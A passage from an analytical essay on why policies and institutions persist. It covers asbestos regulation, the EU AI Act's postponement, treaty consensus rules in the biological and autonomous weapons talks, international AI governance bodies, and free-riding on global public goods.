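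The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tested whether policies last only because people want them. He collected more than 800 state policies that were put to close referendums in the United States since 1900, and compared those that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. Every result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, so chance probably decided many of them, and the two groups should have been similar in other respects. If public support alone determined which policies lasted, both groups should eventually have been in force about equally often.

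Passing narrowly, rather than failing narrowly, made a policy about 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later, according to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a Stanford IRISS profile of his research. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed within a few decades, but after that the gap closed very slowly.

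Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mainly because people stop paying attention after the vote. He found no evidence that policies changed voters' minds or created their own support, which seems to conflict with the policy feedback that Schattschneider saw in tariffs. The two findings may apply to different kinds of policy, since many state referendums do not create an industry with money to defend the result.

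His estimate applies best to close votes. For policies with more than 55 per cent support, he calculated that the effect after a century was about a quarter smaller, because such policies are more likely to pass eventually anyway. Policies that affected more people or attracted more news coverage also persisted less. Among taxes and bills in Congress, he found that a weaker version often passed after the original failed. A policy still in force may also have drifted until it achieves very little.

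For technological risks, the results suggest that a narrow defeat can delay a proposal for decades if the public then loses interest. The proposal might get another chance sooner if the danger stays in the news.

### Asbestos and the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 favoured chemicals that were already on sale. The EPA had to review new chemicals before companies could sell them, but tens of thousands of existing ones, including asbestos, could stay on the market without any safety testing. To restrict an existing chemical, the agency had to find that it posed an "unreasonable risk", a term the Act did not define, and to consider the economic effects. Older products should be tested too, even if it is reasonable to require a stronger case for withdrawing a product than for keeping a new one out, since withdrawal can leave companies with equipment they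 can no longer use.

The EPA used asbestos as a test case for the Toxic Substances Control Act because its dangers were widely known. After reviewing more than 100 studies, the agency concluded in 1986 that asbestos posed an unreasonable risk, and in 1989 it banned most asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives counted for less, and cost about $450 million to $800 million, according to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

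These benefits look small next to an estimate, cited by Rothschild, that asbestos kills more than 40,000 Americans a year. A ban on new products could not prevent disease from past exposure, which often takes decades to appear. The EPA had also declined to quantify many of the ban's benefits, which became a serious weakness when manufacturers sued.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, unanimously struck down the ban in 1991. The Act required the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would reduce the risk enough, but the agency had compared a total ban only with no regulation at all. The choice of comparison affects the cost per life saved. In a hypothetical case, a ban saves 10 lives for $100 million, or $10 million per life. But if warning labels would save 8 of those lives for $10 million, the ban's 2 additional lives cost $45 million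 each.

The judges also refused to let the agency use unquantified benefits as a "trump card" to justify any cost. They criticised the agency for relying on exposure estimates that it had not said it would use until after the public hearings closed. They had less sympathy for the manufacturers' other procedural complaints, most of which they attributed to a "protest everything" approach.

After this defeat the EPA neither reissued the ban nor tried to ban another existing chemical under the unreformed Act. Many officials and campaigners concluded that the Act's cost-benefit test had made bans practically impossible. Rothschild argues that they misunderstood what had gone wrong, and that the agency could have passed the test by using information it already had to quantify the benefits. If so, a mistaken lesson discouraged the agency for decades, which is consistent with Pierson's argument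 about weak learning in politics. However, the court might have rejected better figures too, and the EPA would still have had to compare the ban with milder rules.

Meanwhile the states had passed their own laws on harmful chemicals, more than 1,100 by the 2010s. Manufacturers could not easily make a different product for each state, so they often reformulated to meet the strictest standard. The federal Act's text had not changed, but it no longer gave the industry a single set of rules. As in the veto-player example, drift had made the status quo unattractive to people who had previously blocked change.

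Congress amended the Act in 2016 with support from both parties. The EPA now has to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs. In return, Democrats agreed that federal rules would override more state rules, as the chemical industry wanted. Rothschild thinks they made a poor bargain, because cost-benefit analysis had not been the real obstacle and the agency still struggled to measure harm to health.

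In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the most common type of asbestos, which some companies still used in brakes, gaskets and equipment for making chlorine. The deadlines ranged from months to years, depending on the use. Under the Trump administration the agency considered rewriting the rule, which it said could take two and a half years, but it dropped the plan in July 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule*, 2025).

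Chemical industry associations had sued because they thought the EPA's asbestos rule went too far, and a steelworkers' union, firefighters and health groups because they thought it did not go far enough. According to the campaign group ADAO (2026), one of the challengers, a government lawyer said at the hearing that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ban any chemical.

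The judges never settled that question. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), decided on 19 November, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge because none of the groups had properly shown that the rule injured its members. The industry associations had offered one sentence on this in their opening brief. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) explains that the union had described thousands of exposed workers without naming any. The ban therefore remains in force, but it still does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

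Some companies may also get more time. Olin, one of the few American companies that have used chrysotile to make chlorine, left the lawsuit in May 2026 and asked the EPA for a two-year extension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* (2026).

The asbestos rule's survival is weak evidence that the 2016 reform solved the agency's problems in court. On 15 September 2026, two months before the asbestos decision, the same court threw out the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges found legal errors and a lack of substantial evidence. The EPA had also proposed to leave out of its future risk evaluations some uses and exposures that it considered unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, according to *Toxic Substances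 Control Act in Transition* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

Inertia explains much of the delay over asbestos. A legislature starting from scratch in 1976 probably would not have allowed a known carcinogen onto the market untested. But the budget office's objections and the EPA's weak calculations also contributed to the delay, and better decisions might have produced a lasting ban under the 1976 law.

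### The EU AI Act's changing timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had not specifically covered. The European Union adopted the Act in June 2024, and it came into force that August 1, with duties starting on different dates. Some of the most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which developers have to test and document.

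In 2026 the EU postponed these duties in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The later date is more than seven years after the Commission's original proposal. The postponement took much less time. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of duties would have applied. *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a summary by the law firm Garrigues, calls this "the very last minute".

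The official explanation for the delay is that companies were still waiting for technical standards that would tell them how to comply, and national governments had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. According to the regulation's preamble, keeping the original date would have risked a significant increase in costs. The delay gives the standards committee time to finish, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes, but enforcement still depends on governments setting up their authorities.

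This is a fairly good case for waiting. Even legislators writing the Act from scratch in July 2026 would probably not have made companies follow unfinished standards within days. Institutional inertia explains the missing standards and authorities better than it explains the decision to postpone. Governments had known since 2024 that they would need supervisors, though setting up a new authority also takes money and expertise.

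Late standards explain only some of the changes. The Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now requires only that they take measures to support that understanding. The EU also extended concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones, and moved AI in machinery mostly under separate machinery rules. These changes make more sense as attempts to cut costs and help European companies compete. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) likewise describes the aim as both reducing the regulatory burden and addressing problems in carrying out the Act.

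The same legislation also tightened some rules, so it is hard to interpret as a simple retreat. It banned AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

The veto-player example helps to explain why Parliament and the governments could agree so quickly on the delay. Without an agreement, companies would have come under duties that many could not yet meet with confidence. Supporters of strong rules and supporters of lighter ones both had reason to avoid that. When legislators first negotiated the Act, failure would have left Europe without the new rules, an outcome some of them would have found much easier to accept.

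The delay could have a lasting effect because of an exemption for systems already on sale. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. Postponing the date by 16 months therefore gives companies that much longer to bring stand-alone systems to market under the exemption.

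This exemption resembles the treatment of existing chemicals in 1976, but it should do less damage because companies often redesign software, and a significant redesign ends it. Asbestos, by contrast, can stay the same for a century. The exemption is more worrying for systems that customers rarely replace. A company might also put off a useful safety improvement if the change would bring the whole system under the new rules.

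### Attempts to override state AI laws

In the United States, much of the dispute is about whether states should be able to regulate AI at all. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and supporters later failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome.

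An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so they remain valid unless a court or Congress overrides them. Several federal proposals in 2026 would have overridden them, including the Great American AI Act and Anthropic's draft bill, but Congress had not enacted a general override by early December.

Veto players explain part of the slowness. A bill needs the support of the House, the president and usually 60 of the 100 senators. Some legislators want a single national rulebook with few duties, others will give up state laws only in return for strict federal ones, and others want to leave the states alone. But disagreement with the moratorium explains the lopsided vote in 2025 better than inertia does, because the vote was not a case of a few people blocking a popular change.

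A national rule would protect people in states that have no AI law, but the history of chemical regulation suggests caution about when Congress overrides state laws. State laws gave industry a reason to accept federal chemical reform in 2016. If Congress overrode state AI laws before agreeing on a federal standard, companies would have less reason to support one. If it combined the override with a weak standard, states could no longer fill the gaps.

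## Why treaties and international bodies are hard to redesign

Congress can override a California AI law without the state's consent, but no legislature has that power over countries. With few exceptions, an international rule binds only the governments that accept it, and they can leave many treaties at a few months' notice. Anyone who wants to change a treaty therefore has to persuade governments separately, including those with the most to lose.

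### How consent slows change

After negotiators agree on a treaty, each government usually has to ratify it, often with its legislature's approval, which gives domestic veto players another chance to block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and the treaty is still not in force.

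Amendments are difficult for a similar reason. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the members that accept it. If most members of a weapons treaty add a right of inspection, a member with something to hide can decline the amendment and remain in the treaty under the old rules. A few agreements let a large majority change the rules for everyone. Members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, can tighten certain limits by vote. But a large majority can take a long time to assemble. In 1999, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, adopted an amendment to enlarge its board. The amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of members, and 25 years later it was still well short of that.

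Many disarmament forums work by consensus, adopting a text only if no member formally objects. Suppose that 128 governments decide independently and each has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal. The chance that all of them accept is about 28 per cent (0.99¹²⁸), although the proposal would almost certainly pass if it needed only a two-thirds majority. Real governments do not decide independently, however. A small country may drop a weak objection rather than stand alone, and a government that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet if a more powerful one is already blocking it.

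The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, has 128 members and works by consensus. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank as its supporters tried to win over the two countries:

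| Stage | What members would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

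Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had not authorised him to accept any negotiations. An expert group will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and members will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while Løvold thinks governments serious about the problem will have to go elsewhere.

The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. Both would presumably have taken the same view if the convention had never existed. The consensus rule only let them stop the others from starting negotiations inside the convention, and the others remain free to write a treaty of their own.

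### Adapting an old forum or building a rival

Governments have negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to get a stronger treaty. When its members agreed only on modest limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing countries to write a complete ban, which they finished the following year. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began withdrawing in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack.

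Whether a rival treaty is worthwhile depends on who would join. Suppose that a weak treaty would persuade every country to scrap 20 per cent of its weapons of some type, while a strong one would make its members scrap all of theirs. The strong treaty would remove more weapons than the weak one if the countries willing to join it owned 30 per cent of the world's stock, but half as many if they owned 10 per cent. Many countries that had landmines were willing to give them up. The most advanced AI is concentrated in the United States and China, so a treaty that neither joined would cover very little of it.

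A strong treaty can make a weapon less respectable even among countries that never sign it, but setting up a new forum to negotiate one takes a lot of money and effort. An established forum already has members, meeting rooms, procedures and diplomats who know the subject, and each additional member makes it more useful to the rest. Governments that have spent years there may be reluctant to abandon that work. Those that oppose any new rule can point to the existing talks as a reason not to start others.

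### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The ban covers germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" when a country holds types or quantities that no peaceful purpose justifies. It therefore still applies to weapons made with newer methods, such as a virus designed with AI.

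Members of the Biological Weapons Convention never created a way to check whether anyone was obeying the ban. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged in 1992.

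In 1994 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group to negotiate legally binding additions to the treaty. By spring 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a full draft protocol. Countries would have had to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would have visited some of these at random and investigated suspected violations. That July the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations stopped.

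The doubts about verification were reasonable. A vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons factory, and a country can destroy its stock before a visit and grow more later from a single vial. Suppose two of 1,000 declared sites are making weapons, and a visit raises suspicions at 90 per cent of weapons sites and 5 per cent of innocent ones. Inspectors will suspect about 50 innocent sites and, on average, 1.8 weapons sites, so only about one suspected site in 29 will be making weapons. Further investigation could narrow the list, but it would expose many innocent companies' secrets.

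Iraq's history supports both sides. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had much greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone, yet it took them four years to get Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons. Iraq had presented its main factory, Al Hakam, as an animal-feed plant. But the inspectors eventually exposed the cover story, partly by finding that Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could have used.

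Technical doubts only partly explain what the United States did. Its negotiators had helped weaken the protocol by pressing for limits on visits, to protect American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. In December 2001 they also proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, although a government worried only about one draft could have asked for another. Members suspended their conference for a year. Other countries also disliked parts of the draft, and the American refusal probably spared them having to say so.

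### The working group of 2022

Members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they created a working group to consider it and six other subjects, including scientific advice and international cooperation. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over that decision, said it broke "a 21-year-old deadlock", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group also works by consensus. It failed to finish its report in December 2025, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded, and scheduled more meetings for 2026.

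By August 2026 the draft report was colour-coded, with formally agreed text in green and informally agreed text in yellow. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened that month's session by asking members to formally agree to the yellow passages. A delegation objected to the first one, and others then reopened more passages they had accepted in private. Meyer ended the day early and told delegates to go home and decide whether "they want to be serious".

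The week went better after that, and by its end members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. This percentage overstates how close they were, because it measures quantity rather than importance, and members can withdraw their agreement to any passage if the whole report fails. The unsettled parts included the role of consensus and whether verification arrangements could be legally binding. The United States had raised questions about the latter.

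The objectors did not form a single bloc. Iran and Russia had raised objections at several recent sessions. The United States alone refused to settle the wording on how to choose scientific experts, and it resisted letting non-member donors, such as the European Union, pay into a fund. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out transfer controls as a subject that still deeply divided members. Some want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful work, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help someone make weapons.

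The dispute over exports is a real conflict of interest that would exist without the convention. Reopening agreed passages looks much more like obstruction, since it used up scarce time for little benefit, although some delegates may have received new instructions from their capitals. The institutional inertia comes from members having tied the subjects together, so that a disagreement about export licences can hold up a scientific advisory body that few governments oppose. Had governments started from scratch, they might well have created that body on its own years ago.

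The last session opened on 7 December 2026 with the outcome still unknown. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres, in a message to the session, noted that the convention still had no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance. Even full agreement on the draft would not immediately provide a way to verify compliance. The draft would set up mechanisms for scientific advice and for cooperation, but it would leave verification to another group for further discussion and would not send inspectors.

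The timetable adds to the delay because members hold major review conferences only every five years or so. The working group reports to the 2027 conference, and Meyer warned that if that conference merely started another process, the results might have to wait for the next one, in 2032. Some delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. It has no article on cooperation, so its members could discuss investigations without also settling the argument about trade.

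### How nuclear inspections became stronger

The International Atomic Energy Agency began in 1957 with permanent staff and a board that can take most decisions by majority vote, both of which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Its founding statute gave it the tasks of spreading the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checking that countries do not divert its help to military purposes. In 1974, the US Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had a similar combination of tasks, because promoting reactors conflicted with regulating their safety.

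The agency still has both tasks, but inertia may not be the reason. Many developing countries accepted inspections in return for access to nuclear technology, and they would probably ask for the same bargain today. Some members of the Biological Weapons Convention similarly want easier trade in exchange for stricter rules.

Until 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked the nuclear material that governments had declared. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It passed its routine inspections while secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at a research centre that the inspectors visited. They discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave them the power to search.

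The agency first responded by making more use of its existing powers, which required no new treaty. In 1992 its board affirmed that inspectors could demand special inspections of undeclared sites under existing agreements. It also asked countries to report new nuclear plants when they decided to build them, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived.

Other powers did require new consent. In 1997 the board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it report much more about their nuclear research, mining and trade, and they let inspectors into more places, often with only a day's notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to collect dust that may contain traces of undeclared work.

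The Additional Protocol remains voluntary. By 2025 more than 140 countries had brought it into force, but Brazil and Egypt had not, and Iran had applied it for only two limited periods, the second ending in 2021. The agency's older power to request special inspections also has limits. When it asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

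Even so, the agency had new rules ready six years after the discovery in Iraq, whereas Yeltsin's admission of the Soviet biological programme led to no comparable change. The agency's existing staff and majority voting probably helped. Nuclear weapons are also easier to police, because they need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and countries struggle to make in secret, while bacteria can be grown from a small sample. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the institutions from that of the technology.

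### The international bodies for AI

AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI and set up an annual Global Dialogue where governments, companies and researchers discuss how to govern it. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. The other members could outvote the United States because Assembly resolutions do not bind members as treaties do.

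The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, described what amounts to the Collingridge dilemma for AI, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said AI's abilities were growing faster than governments could adapt.

Older institutions influenced the design of the United Nations' AI panel, partly as examples to avoid. The UN's climate science panel takes six or seven years to complete a set of reports, and governments approve the summaries line by line. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments wanted annual reports on AI and more independence for the experts. They also limited UN staff to administrative support, because UN agencies compete for responsibility and money. Tony Oweke, who wrote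 the article and had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, adds that governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague resolution. The panel can therefore move quickly, but its authority is less secure than an older body's whose conclusions governments have formally accepted.

The first Global Dialogue on AI ended in Geneva on 7 July 2026 with a call for an inclusive system of global governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Its chairs later acknowledged that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of such a system. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Its chairs, from South Korea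 and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also find "common understandings" among governments for a wider United Nations review that September. Such understandings would be only a starting point for any treaty.

Governments have also held AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). China and the United States both signed the Bletchley declaration on the risks of advanced AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the one in Paris. In Seoul, 16 companies made voluntary pledges to publish plans for managing severe risks. None of the summits has produced binding rules.

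A network of national AI safety institutes does more technical work. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in November 2024, without China, and its members compare methods and test models together. It dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, public bodies that evaluate AI mostly rely on developers' own reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily. Even before 1991, nuclear inspectors had much more to work with, because countries were at least legally required to declare their nuclear material.

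### Inertia or rivalry?

In their Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that binding and enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI is currently "close to impossible". They attribute this to competition between the United States and China, weak international institutions, companies with far more money and expertise than their regulators, and a decline in shared facts and values. They doubt that better summits or clearer principles could overcome these obstacles, and think rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis.

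Their central claim is mostly about rivalry. They argue that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home if it wished, and that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Each government also hopes that advanced AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage. Both would have these reasons to refuse a treaty even if there were no existing treaties or international organisations.

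Inertia only partly explains why international institutions are weak. They lack enforcement powers largely because powerful countries never wanted them to have any, and those countries would probably make the same choice again. Consensus rules are a separate obstacle because they also let a country outside the main rivalry block an agreement. Nobody can yet say how much this matters for the most advanced AI, because the United States and China have not agreed on a binding limit that other countries could block.

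Several of the report's other obstacles come from national interests rather than from inertia or rivalry between the two leading powers. Middle-sized countries want access to American or Chinese technology and fear that strict rules would cost them investment. A government may also hope to benefit from other countries' safety efforts without contributing, and both motives would remain even if institutions were designed from scratch.

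Rivals can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the ban on biological weapons in the middle of the Cold War, though the ban had no inspections and the Soviet Union broke it. In 1987 they went further and agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, with inspectors from each country stationed at a missile plant in the other. Copies of an AI model are harder to count than missiles because each one fits on a few disks. Data centres are much easier to find, so China might accept checks on computing equipment more readily than checks on the models themselves.

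Events since March suggest that the United States and China can create a new channel quickly when they want one. In September 2026 they moved to set up an AI dialogue to discuss shared concerns, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). According to the state newspaper Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should remain the main channel but that China was willing to use the bilateral one as well. The two governments did not need to amend a treaty or obtain the consent of 126 other countries to start talking. The dialogue does not commit either of them to restrain its AI companies, and a binding agreement would still require each to believe that it could catch the other cheating.

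## Why global risks are harder to act on than local ones

Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and brings benefits worth 100. A country that pays for the measure and keeps the whole benefit gains 90. If 50 countries share the benefit equally, the country that pays gets back 2 and loses 8, while each of the others gains 2 without paying.

If 50 countries each took a measure against a global risk that cost them 10 and brought every country a benefit of 2, each would pay 10 and receive 100. But any country could then cancel its own measure, saving 10 and losing only 2. Economists call this free-riding, and they call the benefit a global public good because it reaches all countries whether or not they helped pay for it.

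Countries facing a global risk are in a prisoners' dilemma: each does better by not contributing to measures against it, whatever the others do, although all would do better if everyone contributed. A national government can solve the same problem at home by taxing everyone and paying for the measures itself. There is no world government to do this, and Barrett (1999) points out that a decentralised international system may be unable to keep all countries contributing.

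In general, a country acts alone only if its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. If a measure costs 10 and is worth 100 to the world, that share has to be more than 10 per cent. A country with 15 per cent would gain 5 by acting alone, so a few large countries may act where many small ones would not. A much larger total benefit can also make acting alone worthwhile. If the measure were worth 1,000 at the same cost, a country with only 2 per cent of the benefit would receive 20 and gain 10.

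Free-riding should matter least for the greatest dangers, but it does not disappear. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones of how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. Jones's main estimate is over 8 per cent of national income a year, even for people who care nothing about future generations. The estimate assumes that a society gets the full benefit of its spending. A country with a twenty-fifth of the world's income that spent 8 per cent alone would fund only a twenty-fifth of what the whole world would spend at that rate, and it would benefit from any spending by other countries without paying for it.

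Leigh adds that the people with the most to lose from extinction are mostly not yet born, so they cannot vote, buy insurance or sue. If half of the 100 in benefits went to future generations, today's voters in each of the 50 countries would receive only 1.

### Total effort, weakest link and best effort

So far we have assumed that every country's measure adds the same amount to a common total. This is reasonable for carbon dioxide, since a ton does the same damage wherever it comes from. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, distinguishes such cases from public goods that depend on the countries that contribute least, and from those that one country or a small group can supply.

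One country's effort can be enough to deflect an asteroid. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* argues that if a huge asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 25 years, one country would have enough reason to pay for the whole job. A review of *Why Cooperate?* casts more doubt on whether countries will provide goods of this kind, because leaders would rather leave the bill to another country that can afford it. A deadline probably makes the difference, because a country cannot keep waiting for others to launch a rocket when the launch window is about to close, but it can always wait another year before stockpiling vaccines against an unknown disease. In 2022 NASA tested deflection, without needing a treaty first, by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which shortened its orbit by about half an hour.

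Some protections fail if even one country does not take part. Suppose 50 countries must each pay 1 to secure their laboratories, and each gains 2 if all of them do so but nothing otherwise. A government that is sure the others will pay will also pay. If it thinks each of the other 49 has a 99 per cent chance of paying, the chance that all of them will is about 61 per cent, so its expected benefit is 1.22 and it still pays. If it thinks each has a 98 per cent chance, its expected benefit falls to 0.74 and it does not pay. A small loss of confidence is therefore enough to end cooperation, even though no country could gain by free-riding.

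Money can solve the weakest-link problem when a country is willing to act but can't afford to. The other 49 countries would gain 98 between them by paying its bill of 1. Money helps much less when the country wants the dangerous laboratory.

In AI safety, research on how to control AI systems is close to a best-effort problem, because everyone can copy a published method. Restraint is closer to a weakest-link problem, because if one developer releases a model that can help people make weapons, other developers' caution does not protect anyone from that model. Leigh thinks markets further distort the balance between capability and safety, because companies earn money from more capable technology, while their spending on safety also helps their rivals.

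### Sulphur and nitrogen oxides in Europe

Acid rain provides a test of whether countries do more when they keep more of the benefit. In *A Tale of Two Collectives*, Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997) asked why European countries had cut sulphur much faster than nitrogen oxides. Both pollutants come from burning fuel, stay in the air for days and fall as acid on other countries. The published paper covers 25 countries, while Murdoch and Sandler's 1994 working version covers 26 and includes the full data.

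| | Sulphur | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Helsinki Protocol, 1985 | Sofia Protocol, 1988 |
| Target | 30% below 1980 level by 1993 | Back to 1987 level by the end of 1994 |
| Largest source in 1980 | Power stations, 47% | Vehicles and other mobile sources, 54% |
| Average share landing in the country that emitted it | 25% | 4% |

The last row comes from a table called a transport matrix, which records how much of each country's pollution falls on itself and on every other country. For example, Belgium emitted 226,000 tons of sulphur in 1985. Of this, 42,800 tons (19 per cent) fell on Belgium, 24,700 on West Germany and 23,800 on France. About a third fell outside the 26 countries.

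If damage is distributed among countries in the same proportions as the pollution, a sulphur-cutting measure that costs the average country 10 and prevents 100 worth of damage overall would prevent 25 of it at home. A measure to cut nitrogen oxides with the same cost and total benefit would prevent only 4 at home. The average country would therefore gain by cutting sulphur even if no other country did.

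Some countries were far from average. In 1985, about 105,500 tons of sulphur from the 26 countries fell on Norway, of which 11,300 tons came from Norway itself and 21,200 from Britain. If Norway had stopped all its own emissions, it would have removed only about a tenth of this sulphur. Only about 1 per cent of Britain's emissions fell on Norway. Britain did not ratify the Helsinki Protocol, and its emissions were slightly higher in 1990 than in 1985.

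Many countries cut their sulphur emissions before the sulphur protocol obliged them to. Austria, Denmark, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden had cut theirs by more than 30 per cent by 1985. On average, countries had already made two-thirds of the required cut when they adopted the protocol, according to *Transnational Public Goods* (2001). Nitrogen oxide emissions showed no clear downward trend, and rose substantially in Norway, the Soviet Union, Britain and Yugoslavia in the early 1980s, so the Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides required little.

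Murdoch and Sandler then estimated what predicts a country's voluntary cuts, those beyond the treaty target. Their model treats each country as a single decision-maker that takes other countries' cuts as given. For sulphur, richer and politically freer countries cut more. Countries cut less when less pollution arrived from abroad, as free-riding would predict. In the preferred estimate, each one-ton drop in sulphur from abroad was associated with about 3.9 tons less in voluntary cuts. Since a quarter of a country's sulphur lands at home, emitting 3.9 tons more would replace almost exactly the ton its neighbours had removed.

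The same figure for nitrogen oxides was between 6 and 9 tons. If only 4 per cent of emissions land at home, 9 extra tons put back about a third of a ton there, so countries were offsetting less of their neighbours' cuts than they did with sulphur. The figure therefore doesn't support Murdoch and Sandler's inference that free-riding was stronger for nitrogen oxides.

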